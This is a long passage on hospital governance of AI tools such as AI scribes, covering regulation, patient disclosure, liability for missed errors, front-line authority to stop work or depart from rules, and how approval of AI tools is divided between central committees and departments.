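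In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision-support software from the FDA's device rules. To qualify, the software must give recommendations to health professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let professionals review the basis for each recommendation so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In guidance revised in January 2026, the FDA added that it would generally not enforce its device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. Exempt tools therefore reach hospitals without FDA review, on the assumption that a clinician will judge their advice.

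That assumption holds only if clinicians feel free to disagree with the tool, and the law protects them unevenly. California forbids hospitals to retaliate against staff who complain about unsafe care, and presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 120 days of the complaint. This would help a nurse who reported a faulty alert more clearly than one who overrode it without complaining to anyone. A union contract could protect the second nurse by barring discipline for any override that a nurse makes in good faith and explains in the record.

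### What patients are told

Article 26 of the EU AI Act will require hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them, but only for the uses listed in Annex III. A hospital would have to tell a patient that an AI tool is triaging her in the emergency department, but Article 26 wouldn't require it to tell her about the alert that monitors her bed once she reaches a ward.

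US states have different rules on telling patients about AI. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients. California requires health facilities to label AI-written messages about a patient's health, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them first. California's exemption roughly writes Atiku's drafting fiction into law, since a clinician's review makes the label unnecessary.

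For scribes, Atiku found that official guidance is more consistent about informing patients than about asking for their consent. Australia's safety commission accepts posters in the waiting room, whereas Saskatchewan's privacy commissioner wants express written consent. Ontario's privacy commissioner says patients who refuse should receive the same or similar care. Few of the documents specify who writes the notes when a patient refuses. A doctor who has to type them herself when the clinic is running late has a reason to explain the choice less clearly.

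*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) suggests that for low-risk uses such as drafting notes, a brief statement that AI helped and the clinician reviewed the result may be enough. For diagnosis or treatment, it suggests that the doctor also explain the remaining uncertainty and the patient's right to ask questions or, where the law allows, to decline. A hospital that prints the brief statement on a leaflet is promising patients that its doctors will review the AI's output, so it should know whether they have time to do so.

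### Blame and the duty to check

Clinicians can complain that the hospital chose the AI scribe and the vendor keeps changing it, but the doctor's name is on the note. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Pan and colleagues argue that accountability should follow control. The doctor would answer for her judgement about the patient, the hospital for local testing and monitoring, and the developer for the design and its known limitations. They offer no data to support this proposal, but some clinicians seem to want something similar. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 22 clinicians interviewed linked their trust in AI to clear accountability and their institution's endorsement.

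The reply is that a professional who signs a note must check it, because nobody else can. The doctor was in the room, and neither the executive nor the vendor knows whether she said 5 or 50. For decades, doctors have signed letters typed from their dictation on the same understanding. She would also have less reason to read the note if she didn't have to answer for it.

The doctor does seem best placed to catch the error, but that doesn't make her at fault whenever one gets through. In the earlier invented example, one draft in 500 contains a wrong dose and doctors catch nine in ten of them. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day will meet a wrong dose every 25 working days, or about nine times a year, and will miss roughly one of them. The hospital accepted the scribe's risk on the assumption that she would catch errors at exactly this rate. If it then calls her negligent for the one she missed,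 it is blaming her for a risk that its executives accepted.

She can't check perfectly either. If she has 20 consultations of 15 minutes each, replaying the recordings would take five hours, and spending two minutes checking each draft against her memory would take 40 minutes. If a hospital buys the scribe to save each doctor an hour a day, then fills the whole hour with extra patients, it has in effect planned for her not to check.

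Experiments suggest that nine in ten may be optimistic. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced group was correct only about 20% of the time, and the most experienced about 45%.

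In the same year, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73% of the time unaided, and advice from a deliberately biased model cut this by 11 percentage points. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used didn't significantly help. Software that reads X-rays doesn't qualify for the FDA's exemption, but the result is still worrying because the exemption relies on clinicians being able to judge the basis of a recommendation.

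A doctor checking a scribe's drafts may well do better than these clinicians because she remembers what she said, but she may also do worse because most of the drafts she reads will be fine. If the hospital tests its doctors with planted errors, the results would also matter in court. A doctor who misses an error is hard to call negligent if most competent colleagues miss that kind of error under normal clinic conditions, but she has a weaker excuse if nearly all of them catch it.

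When a deterioration alert fails to fire, professionals cannot be blamed for not checking it, because there is nothing to check. Nurses should still watch their patients, but the hospital has to answer for having relied on the alert.

### What a hospital cannot hand down

A hospital can delegate most of the work of approving and supervising an AI tool. Its analysts can test the tool, its committee can review the results, and named clinicians can oversee its use. A doctor who uses an AI scribe can check each note and explain the scribe to her patient.

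A hospital can't delegate its responsibility for choosing a tool. In Canada, the national body Canada Health Infoway published a list of nine approved AI scribe vendors, and Manitoba's health authority strongly advises providers to use endorsed products. Ontario's privacy commissioner still insists that each organisation do its own checks, even when it buys from an approved list.

In England, top management must accept the residual risk under DCB0160, whoever prepared the safety case. American hospitals remain bound by the discrimination rule even if they leave the search for biased tools to a contractor. Once Article 26 applies, a European hospital will have to give its overseers real authority and suspend a tool that appears dangerous. A manager can carry out these duties on the hospital's behalf, but the hospital is still in breach if the manager doesn't.

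In English law, a hospital with a "non-delegable" duty to a patient can give the work to somebody else but remains liable if they do it carelessly. Atiku notes that NHS England's guidance on AI scribes raises the possibility of this kind of liability.

The clinician, too, has duties she can't pass on. She can't leave her judgement about a patient to the scribe, or defend a note she never read by saying the hospital approved the software. Pan and colleagues would leave final diagnoses and chemotherapy doses to doctors, however good the tool is.

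A hospital may write a policy that makes clinicians responsible for every error in an AI-drafted note. It could use the policy to discipline a doctor who signed a note with the wrong dose. But the patient never agreed to the policy, so she can still sue the hospital for buying an AI scribe it hadn't tested or for leaving its doctors no time to read the drafts.

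## Front-line authority to stop work or depart from a rule

A hospital that holds a doctor responsible for every note she signs ought to give her some power over the scribe that drafts them. Hospitals often say they "empower" front-line staff, which could mean any of three quite different things:

- **Stopping:** halting a task or switching off a tool without asking first.
- **Departing from a rule:** breaking a rule on one occasion, because following it in an emergency would do more harm.
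- **Accepting a continuing risk:** deciding that work will carry on for weeks or years despite a known danger.

Suppose the imaginary hospital requires doctors to read each of the AI scribe's drafts before it enters the record. A nurse who switches off the scribe because it is garbling a patient's words has stopped a tool. A doctor who releases an unread draft when a patient collapses, so that the emergency team can see what medicines he takes, has departed from a rule. A manager who lets doctors skip the reading on busy afternoons has accepted a continuing risk. The doctor and the manager both let unread drafts into the record, but the doctor did so once, for a reason that ended with the emergency.

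Industries in which one mistake can kill many people tend to let almost everyone stop work. They let a few people depart from rules under certain conditions, and they rarely let anyone on the front line accept a continuing risk. The likely reason is that these decisions do different amounts of harm when they are wrong. A needless stop usually wastes some time, but a needless departure removes a precaution just when things are going badly, and a wrongly accepted risk can expose people to harm for years.

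### All three powers on an oil platform

The US federal regulation *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, at 30 CFR 250.1930, requires offshore oil and gas companies to give everyone on a platform, including contractors, "stop work authority". This is the authority and responsibility to stop work or refuse a task "without fear of reprisal" when there is imminent danger. Imminent danger means anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental damage. Anyone who receives an order to stop must obey it immediately, and the person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops safely.

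The person with "ultimate work authority", rather than the worker who stopped the job, decides when it restarts. This person makes the final decisions about what happens on the platform (30 CFR 250.1931). They must determine that the danger has passed or never existed, and must record the decision to restart in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone on board must know who holds the authority at any moment, including when it passes to somebody else. If two rigs are working together, one person holds it for both.

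In an emergency, the same person may take whatever action they judge most effective. But before a company makes a lasting change to its equipment, procedures, staffing, materials or operating conditions, it must review the technical basis and the effect on safety, and management must approve the change. A deckhand can therefore stop an overloaded crane but cannot authorize it to lift such loads in future.

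The government added these stop-work rules in 2013, three years after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 men. Under company policy, workers on that rig could already stop a job they thought unsafe, but nobody did when the crew misread a pressure test that evening. A written right to stop work is therefore weak evidence that anyone will use it. To keep workers aware of this right, the current rules require companies to include it in the safety analysis for each job, teach it to new arrivals and review it at safety meetings.

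A hospital could copy much of this for its AI scribe. Any doctor or nurse could switch the scribe off in their own clinic, and a named person would decide when to switch it back on and record why. Hospitals may easily forget the rule about restarting. If anyone can restart the scribe, the next person on shift who disagrees with the stop can undo it.

The offshore threshold would suit the scribe less well. A nurse who has found three invented doses in a week has found a serious problem but could hardly say that a death is imminent. A hospital would do better to let staff stop the scribe whenever they reasonably doubt its output. It could be stricter about when staff may stop a deterioration alert, because a ward would find the alert harder to do without.

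### When stopping is not enough

The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) makes an airline captain directly responsible for the aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. The captain cannot stop in mid-air, but in an emergency that requires immediate action, the captain may deviate from any of the general flight rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency".

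A captain whose cabin loses pressure can descend without clearance from air traffic control. According to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015), the captain must then notify the controllers as soon as possible and get an amended clearance. The FAA can also ask for a written report afterwards. But the captain cannot decide that the airline will keep flying a plane with a broken instrument. The airline may do that only if the instrument is on an FAA-approved list, and the captain can still refuse to fly the plane.

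Nuclear operators can shut down a reactor, but its fuel keeps producing heat. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor shut down within seconds, but part of its core melted over the next few hours. In such an emergency, operators may have to do something that the plant's licence forbids. In *NRC Proposes to Permit Utilities to Take Certain Emergency Actions* (1982), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed to make clear that operators could take such actions.

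The resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows a reasonable departure from the licence or the plant's technical limits when it is immediately needed to protect the public and there is no obvious permitted action that would protect people equally well. Under 50.54(y), the person who approves the departure must be at least a licensed senior operator, who is qualified to direct work at the reactor's controls.

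Some people in the industry were unsure what "minimum" meant. A planning template that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved required the emergency director, the highest-ranking official at the plant, to get a senior operator's approval for a departure. The Commission explained in a proposed clarification, *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), that plants could keep this arrangement but did not have to. The senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve a departure. If someone more senior is available, the decision passes to that person, who need not hold an operator's licence or get the senior operator's agreement.

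This shifts the decision towards senior officials, whereas the principle of deference to expertise would shift it towards whoever understands the reactor best. Relying on rank has some merit here, because a departure might affect people far beyond the control room and a senior official has to answer for that. But an official without a licence could overrule the person who knows the controls. Requiring both to agree would reduce that danger but take time the plant may not have.

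| Power | Who may use it | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop work offshore | Everyone on the platform | Imminent danger | The person with ultimate work authority decides whether to restart |
| Depart from a flight rule | The captain | An in-flight emergency that needs immediate action | The captain tells air traffic control, and reports in writing if the FAA asks |
| Depart from a nuclear licence | A licensed senior operator or someone more senior | The public needs protection at once and no permitted action is obviously as good | The plant reports the departure to the regulator within an hour |
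| Make a lasting change offshore | Management | After a review of the change | The company trains affected staff before work starts |

### Who decides on an aircraft carrier

Much of the enthusiasm for front-line authority comes from studies of American aircraft carriers in the 1980s. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight decks where crews refuel aircraft with the engines running, close to live bombs, while other planes land. Many of the sailors are about 20 years old. The Navy has a steep hierarchy, but the researchers found that even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck has a duty to suspend flights immediately if he sees a serious enough problem. Events on the deck can happen too quickly for him to ask permission first. His superiors may review or criticise his judgement later, but they won't punish him for being wrong,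 and they often congratulate him publicly if he was right.

*Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994), an observational study of two nuclear-powered carriers, also found that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions and that the way crews made decisions changed often. In a later account of this research, *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts wrote that decisions move to the people with the most relevant expertise, whatever their rank, during emergencies and very busy periods, but stay with the hierarchy during routine work. A sailor who sees a loose bolt on the deck can stop a landing, but the hierarchy sets the maintenance schedule.

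This takes a lot of training. Rochlin and colleagues compared a carrier to "one gigantic school", in which everyone except the most junior sailors teaches as well as learns. It has to be, because almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so and half of the officers change every year. Long-serving petty officers, who move between similar ships, carry much of the practical knowledge. When the Navy cut one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise at sea, and the researchers saw that the risks rose.

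Carriers also use what Roberts calls a "buddy system", in which a second crew member watches while the first does a job. At the time of the research, carriers used 20 different communication devices, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's own voice, so that an urgent message could get through if one failed. Managers left operational decisions to the people near the work, but monitored them and stepped in when something was about to go wrong.

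A hazard is more likely to be challenged if many people are authorized to stop the work. Suppose five people can see a hazard, and each has a 30% chance of noticing it and calling a halt if authorized to do so. If only one is authorized, the hazard goes unchallenged 70% of the time. If all five are authorized and act independently, it goes unchallenged only about 17% of the time (0.7 to the power of 5). But they may not act independently, and adding people helps much less if each expects the others to speak up.

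### Do the carrier studies apply to hospitals?

The original research covered only Navy carriers, the American air traffic control system and one nuclear power plant. Roberts acknowledges that the researchers studied parts of these organisations that may not represent the whole, such as flight operations on a carrier. She also concedes that most research in the field begins by picking organisations that seem reliable. If less reliable organisations also let junior staff stop work, that authority may not explain the difference in reliability.

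She illustrates a related problem with a story, probably untrue, about an army gun crew. Each time the gun fired, one soldier stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a First World War veteran explained that the soldier was holding the horses. Some of the practices that researchers admired on carriers may be equally useless.

If a sailor sees a loose bolt in front of an aircraft and has to find an officer before stopping the landing, the aircraft may reach the bolt first. This is one reason to let sailors stop a landing that doesn't depend on an unexplained correlation. A single carrier that lost two weeks of preparation also provides some evidence that training matters.

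Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, and her colleagues made a different objection in 2009. People close to the work know their own part of it, but accidents can result from several decisions that each looked safe to the person who made it. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to let front-line staff accept continuing risks. It has less force against letting them stop, because needless stops are less likely to combine into an accident. (They still can, if aircraft waiting to land are short of fuel.)

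Hospitals also differ from carriers in three ways. Gene Rochlin, one of the carrier researchers, later listed the defining features of a high-reliability organisation, in a list that Roberts reproduces. One is that people notice and criticise any decline in service or safety almost immediately. That is often untrue in a hospital, where an invented dose can go unnoticed in a patient's record for months. A carrier also has one captain, whereas hospital doctors and nurses may answer to different people. Finally, a sailor who stops a landing may be protecting himself and his friends, but a nurse who stops a surgeon is protecting a stranger and has to keep working with the surgeon afterwards.

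Hospitals can't use staff turnover as an excuse, though, because aircraft carriers manage with young crews who keep leaving. Vogus and colleagues report that, in hospitals, high-reliability practices were more strongly linked to fewer medication errors where staff used care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a condition. Such plans could well make stopping easier, because a nurse can challenge a doctor more confidently when both know what the next step should be. But in a network of American children's hospitals, researchers tested several components of high reliability and found that only a culture of safety was associated with less serious harm.

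### Nurses who can halt a procedure

The most direct hospital evidence concerns central lines, tubes that doctors insert into a large vein, usually in the neck, chest or groin. Bacteria can enter the blood along the tube and cause a dangerous infection. At Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, Sean Berenholtz and colleagues had nurses in a surgical intensive care unit use a checklist to monitor insertions. If a doctor skipped a step, the nurse could stop the procedure, except in an emergency.

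In the first month, nurses had to intervene in 12 of 38 catheter insertions, which is especially useful evidence because it shows that they used their authority. The infection rate fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) at the start of 1998 to zero at the end of 2002.

The Keystone project took this approach to intensive care units across Michigan. Doctors had to wash their hands, cover the patient with sterile drapes and wear sterile clothing, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove lines that patients no longer needed. Here, too, nurses could stop an insertion that wasn't an emergency. In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported the results from 103 units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero within three months. The mean, which is more sensitive to the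 worst units, fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

Keystone's results don't establish how much of the fall in infections came from the authority to stop work. The project had no control group, and the units also received carts stocked with the necessary supplies, trained team leaders, regular data on their own infections and a broader safety programme. When England later ran a similar project, infections fell sharply, but they also fell in units that had not yet started, so some of Michigan's improvement might have happened without the project.

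Even so, Keystone shows that a hospital can give nurses this power over doctors without limiting it to one exceptional unit. The conditions were favourable because the nurse was checking a short list of visible steps and the doctor could usually correct a mistake in a minute or two. A nurse who doubts an AI scribe's note has no such list, and may not have heard what the doctor said. If a hospital wants her to stop the scribe, it should probably give her concrete triggers, such as a note that lists a drug the patient has never taken or describes the wrong patient.

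### Stopping the line at Virginia Mason

In 2002, Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle adopted a broader power to stop work, modelled on the one in Toyota's factories. A Toyota worker who sees a fault pulls a cord that summons a team leader, and the line stops if they can't fix the problem in time. At Virginia Mason, any employee who sees something likely to harm a patient must report it at once and stop whatever could cause further harm. Managers then investigate and can take a clinician off duty until they have resolved the problem.

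According to a 2005 white paper from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American charity, these "patient safety alerts" rose from about three a month in 2002 to 17 a month by the end of 2004. The increase suggests staff became more willing to use the system, though it could also mean managers encouraged them to report smaller problems. The hospital had roughly 5,000 employees, so 17 alerts a month is only about one for every 300 employees.

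These counts don't show whether patients were safer. Virginia Mason was also applying Toyota's methods to many other parts of its work, from the layout of clinics to the ordering of supplies, so nobody can attribute its later improvements to the alerts alone. The most useful feature to copy may be that staff who stop work get help, because a nurse who switches off an AI scribe and then has to deal with an angry clinic alone is unlikely to do it again.

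### Calling a team without the doctor's permission

Rapid response teams give nurses a related power. If a patient on an ordinary ward is getting worse, the nurse can call in emergency care specialists without first persuading the patient's own doctor. The call interrupts a treatment plan that may be failing, though it does not stop a task.

In 2005 Ken Hillman and colleagues published the MERIT trial, which tested medical emergency teams in 23 Australian hospitals. They randomly chose 12 hospitals to introduce a team and left the other 11 as they were. The 12 hospitals trained staff for four months, and the trial then ran for six months. Staff could call the team if a patient's breathing, pulse, blood pressure or consciousness crossed a set limit, or if they were seriously worried about the patient.

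The researchers counted cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care. The combined rate was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams and 5.9 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Staff in the hospitals with teams made more emergency calls, at 8.7 per 1,000 admissions compared with 3.1 in the others. But many patients in the hospitals with teams met the calling criteria well before an unplanned admission to intensive care, and staff called the team for only 30% of them.

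That figure makes the result hard to interpret. If a team prevented half of the crises it attended, but staff called it for only 30% of the patients who needed it, it would prevent just 15% of crises, an effect that a trial of this size could miss. Rates of cardiac arrest and unexpected death also fell in both groups, so the comparison hospitals may have improved for unrelated reasons. MERIT is therefore better evidence about offering nurses this power than about what happens when they use it.

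Later research is more encouraging but weaker in design. In 2015 Ritesh Maharaj and colleagues combined 29 studies and found that rapid response teams were associated with 13% lower hospital mortality among adults and 35% fewer cardiac arrests. Most of the studies compared hospitals before and after they introduced a team, and hospitals were improving in other ways over the same years. Overall, it is quite likely that the teams help, but a hospital that only announces a right to call one should expect little benefit.

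### A policy for overriding policies

Los Angeles General Medical Center, a large public hospital, formally lets staff depart from its rules. Brad Spellberg, one of its senior doctors, described this "policy to override policies" in a medical journal. *Breaking the rules to save lives*, Joseph's article for a consultancy, gives two of Spellberg's examples of rules that harmed patients. One patient urgently needed surgery, but staff turned him away because he had no identification after a mugging. Another lived alone and couldn't schedule a procedure because the hospital required somebody to take patients home. In both cases staff had to appeal to senior leaders before the patient could get care.

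Under the policy, staff may override a rule if they reasonably believe that doing so is best for the patient or for staff. They must document the reason, and the hospital monitors the exceptions. This power is much broader than the captain's, which requires an emergency and immediate action. Joseph defends it by pointing to the Ritz-Carlton hotels, where employees may spend up to $2,000 to solve a guest's problem. But an employee's misjudgment there loses the hotel at most $2,000, while a clerk who waives the escort rule may send home a sedated patient who then collapses alone. Somebody with clinical knowledge should therefore at least agree to the exception.

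Joseph gives no figures for how often staff use the policy or how the exceptions turn out, but he relays Spellberg's observation that staff may need fewer overrides once they know they have the authority. *A Once-in-a-Generation Transformation*, by Spellberg, Coffey and colleagues, reports that the hospital's mortality rate fell between July 2023 and March 2025, while its grade from Leapfrog, an organisation that rates hospital safety, rose from C to A. Over the same 21 months the hospital hired 273 clinicians and tried to change its whole culture. The paper doesn't claim that even the hiring caused these improvements, and they can't be credited to the override policy.

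Staff depart from rules whether or not a policy allows it. In *Registered nurses' perceptions and experiences of autonomy*, a nurse describes sending a patient to an appointment at another hospital with a cannula (a small tube in a vein) still in his arm, although her trust's policy was to remove it. His veins were difficult, and he might have missed a dose of antibiotics if colleagues had struggled to replace it. In *When Things Go Right*, a study of an American emergency department, one response describes a power cut that disabled a medicine cabinet while a patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. A nurse got glucose by using the override on a cabinet in another area.

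Both nurses seem to have judged well, but people rarely volunteer stories about exceptions that went badly. Under a formal policy, the hospital hears about those as well as the successes, and it can also discover that a rule is bad. *Breaking the Rules for Better Care* (Berwick, Loehrer and Gunther-Murphy, 2017) describes asking staff and patients which rules they would break or change to improve care. Most of the suggestions from staff were not about their own working conditions.

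Changing a bad rule is better than overriding it every week. If staff keep making the same exception, they have in effect accepted a continuing risk that nobody has reviewed. In the scribe example, a doctor who releases one unread draft in an emergency has a good reason. If 40 drafts are logged as released unread in a month, the executive who accepted the scribe's risk needs to know, because they assumed that doctors would read the drafts.

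### Duties without the power to refuse

Hospitals delegate tasks more readily than authority. In *Formal responsibility and task execution*, Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues studied how a Dutch university hospital manages blood-thinning drugs before surgery. The written guidelines assigned most of the work to the surgeon or anaesthetist. Eight staff members described actual practice in a discussion of about 70 minutes. People in 13 roles carried out the tasks, but only three roles were formally responsible for them.

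The people who did the tasks still felt responsible. One junior doctor wasn't sure he or she really was responsible, "but it feels that way". A nurse said she would not simply hand over a pill and hope for the best. Staff said they needed to feel capable of a task and have clear, complete information before they could accept responsibility for it. They also needed to feel safe saying no, which was harder for newcomers. Some staff put off asking for help when colleagues looked busy.

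One discussion in one hospital can't show how common this is, and the study did not test whether a right to refuse would make patients safer. But a sense of responsibility helps a hospital only if staff can act on it. A nurse who doubts an AI scribe's medication list but has no power to hold it back can only worry or give the drugs anyway.

*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (2026), a study that drew on online discussions among health workers, includes a nurse's account of plans to discharge a baby from a neonatal unit. Both the nurses and the doctors thought the discharge unsafe, and every nurse declined to sign the paperwork. The nurse manager completed it, and the discharge went ahead because another department had approved it. This is one anonymous account, and people who replied to it doubted that the other department had that authority. The nurses in the account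 could only refuse to sign, whereas on an oil platform, one objection based on imminent danger would have stopped the work until a known person decided to restart it.

Staff may also hesitate to use a power they have. In *Using symbiotic empirical ethics to explore the significance of relationships*, a head of midwifery in the NHS recalls relaxing the rules on visitors so that staff could make exceptions, such as for very young or traumatised women. She had worked out the policy with the staff and promised to support whatever they decided, but they still came to ask her whether a particular woman could have her mother with her. She told them the decision was theirs, but it took "a very long time" before they would make it themselves.

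## Delegating approval to departments and clinicians

Hospitals should be more cautious about delegating the power to approve an AI tool than the power to switch one off. A department that approves an AI scribe may expose thousands of patients to its mistakes for years, while a nurse who switches one off usually affects one clinic for one afternoon. But a hospital can't easily make every approval decision centrally, because more products now include AI than one committee can examine.

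### Four ways to divide the decision

A hospital can have a central body decide on every tool, or let departments decide on low-risk tools and refer the rest to the central body. It can also approve a range of tools centrally and let departments choose freely from them. Or it can leave the choice to individual clinicians.

Hackensack Meridian Health comes closest to full central control. Three central groups manage its AI, and every tool goes through the same structured review, including those its own staff built. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, relies on a 25-member committee from technology, clinical care, ethics, mission and finance. According to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), the committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI and dropped a scribe vendor that couldn't meet its requirements on patient data. In *Environment scan of generative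 AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (2025), 22 of 36 respondents at American research institutions said decisions about generative AI were made from the top down, but a survey this small is only weak evidence of what most hospitals do.

Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, delegates much more. Its teams evaluate, approve and introduce AI within their own domains, such as clinical care or billing, and aim to decide within 30 days. Riskier proposals need approval from a higher level. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Intermountain turns AI into a tailwind*, an Intermountain executive describes dozens of projects a month, a few of which need the board's approval. Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, publishes a simpler scheme in which department heads approve low-risk tools, a committee approves medium-risk ones, and the board or a chief AI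 officer approves the rest. The scheme classes scheduling as low risk and clinical documentation as medium risk, so an AI scribe would need approval from the committee rather than a department head.

A hospital can approve a range of AI tools and let departments or clinicians choose among them, much as doctors choose drugs from a formulary. For example, a hospital with two approved scribes could let each department pick one. Mass General Brigham in Boston uses scribes from two companies (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI reduces clinician burnout at Mass General Brigham, Emory*). Athenahealth, which makes record systems for clinics, sells a product that lets each doctor choose between two scribes and switch without learning a new screen (Fierce Healthcare's *Athenahealth debuts ambient scribe choose-your-player product with Suki, iScribe*).

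England has a national list of AI scribe suppliers, but it provides much less assurance than a formulary because the suppliers certify themselves. NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* leaves "all assurance and decision-making" to the local organisation. If a trust let its departments choose anything on the list, they would be using tools that nobody had reviewed for safety.

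Doctors at Mount Sinai in New York chose to use an AI tool before anyone had decided that they could. *Have a thorny medical question?* (Miami Herald, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that a third of the system's 9,000 doctors were already regular users of OpenEvidence, an AI app that answers medical questions. Executives learned this at a meeting with the company that makes the app.

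### Why decide centrally, and why locally

Size gives a central committee bargaining power. A vendor can ignore one clinic that objects to how it uses patients' data, but few vendors can ignore 150 hospitals. A committee that has reviewed fifty tools will also recognise a weak test report sooner than a department reading its first. The department that benefits from a tool often doesn't bear the harm. If an AI scribe records a wrong dose in an outpatient note, the error may hurt the patient months later on a surgical ward whose staff had no part in choosing the tool.

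One argument for letting departments and clinicians approve AI tools is that a central committee may not be able to keep up with proposals. Lee Schwamm of Yale New Haven Health told HealthLeaders that about 15% of its digital applications openly used AI and that the share could reach 60% within a year. Suppose a committee meets for two hours a month and spends 20 minutes on each proposal, so it can review six a month. If 24 arrive each month, the backlog grows by 18 a month and reaches 216 after a year.

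Local staff also notice different mistakes from those a committee would. Intermountain's chief executive, Rob Allen, described a nurse's note about housekeepers preparing a room. The AI summary of the note said that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A ward nurse would probably spot this at once, but a committee looking at an average accuracy score might never see it.

None of these hospitals has published a comparison showing that its arrangement harms fewer patients. CommonSpirit's committee refused 17 proposals, but that doesn't establish whether it refused the right ones. Whether a department should approve a tool itself may best depend on where the tool's failures would show up. If a dermatology clinic's reminder software breaks, the clinic has empty appointments and every reason to fix it, so the clinic can reasonably decide for itself. The case for local approval is weaker for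 a scribe, because its errors spread through the shared record and the people who encounter them may not know where they came from.

| Arrangement | Works well when | Goes wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| The centre decides everything | Few tools arrive and each affects many departments | The queue grows until staff stop asking |
| Departments decide on low-risk tools | Somebody outside the department sets the risk level | The department grades its own tool as low risk |
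| Departments choose from an approved range | The approved products do the same job in similar ways | A product gains functions that the centre never examined |
| Clinicians choose for themselves | The clinician can check each answer before using it | The harm reaches people the clinician never meets |

### When small risks add up

Suppose a hospital's 400 clinicians each write 15 AI-drafted notes a day for 220 days a year, or 1,320,000 notes a year in total, and miss one serious error in every 50,000 notes. This error rate matches the earlier invented figures, in which doctors miss one wrong dose in every 5,000 notes, if one in ten of those errors is serious. The hospital should then expect about 26 missed serious errors a year, or one every two weeks.

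If the clinicians are divided into 40 departments of ten, each department would write 33,000 notes a year and average 0.66 serious errors, or about two every three years. Chance would spread these errors unevenly. In a typical year, about 21 departments would have none, 14 would have one, and five or six would have more than one. About half the department heads could truthfully say that they had seen no serious harm all year. Most of the others would have seen a single case, which would look very much like one doctor's lapse.

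Each head might sensibly accept a risk of that size, especially if the scribe saves every clinician an hour a day. But if all forty do, the hospital can expect 26 serious errors a year, and nobody has decided to accept that total. Splitting the risk can also lower its score on a risk matrix, because harm every 18 months rates as less likely than harm every fortnight.

One person therefore has to be responsible for the scribe's total risk across the hospital. This person would estimate the hospital-wide error rate, ask an executive to accept the whole risk, and have the power to limit the scribe's use if the estimate proved wrong. At Baptist Health, according to the Advisory Board (2025), "portfolio leads" for areas such as pharmacy, clinical services and finance connect departments with the AI oversight committee. A lead could add up the risks within one area, but a scribe that every area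 uses still needs one person responsible for its total risk.

The owner would also notice changes that no department could. If an update doubled the error rate, a department's expected number would rise from 0.66 to 1.32 a year, which its head could hardly tell from bad luck. Across the hospital, the number would rise from about 7 to 13 in three months, which chance would rarely produce. (This assumes that staff report the errors, and many may not.)

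A total of 26 serious errors may be acceptable, because doctors who type their own notes make mistakes too. If typed notes would have contained 40 serious errors, the scribe is an improvement. CommonSpirit makes a related comparison on the dashboard that tracks its 260 active AI tools, where it also shows that 120 people died in North American hospital car parks and garages in one year. The comparison is a fair warning against treating AI as uniquely dangerous. It also shows why totals matter, because a hospital with one death in its car park would have had no reason to suspect a pattern.

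### The terms of a delegation

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends central coordination with local accountability. It advises hospitals to make clear who has control, how staff report harm and how problems are escalated, and to maintain a list of every AI tool in use. A hospital can put most of this in writing before a department approves anything. The table lists seven terms and shows how the imaginary hospital might apply them to its outpatient department.

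| Term | What the hospital settles | Example for the outpatient department |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tools, tasks and places the delegation covers | It may choose between two approved scribes for clinic notes, but not for chemotherapy clinics |
| Risk ceiling | The largest risk the department may accept | No more than one serious error expected a year, and no tool whose output nobody checks |
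| Competence | What the person deciding must know | The lead doctor has completed training and can call on a hospital data analyst |
| Independence | Who grades the risk | A clinician from another department, who did not propose the scribe |
| Expiry | When the authority ends | After 12 months, or as soon as the vendor replaces the model |
| Duty to escalate | What the department must pass upwards, and how fast | Any serious error within a day, and any new function before staff use it |
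| Suspension | Who may stop the tool at once | Any clinician in her own clinic, and an on-call safety lead across the hospital |

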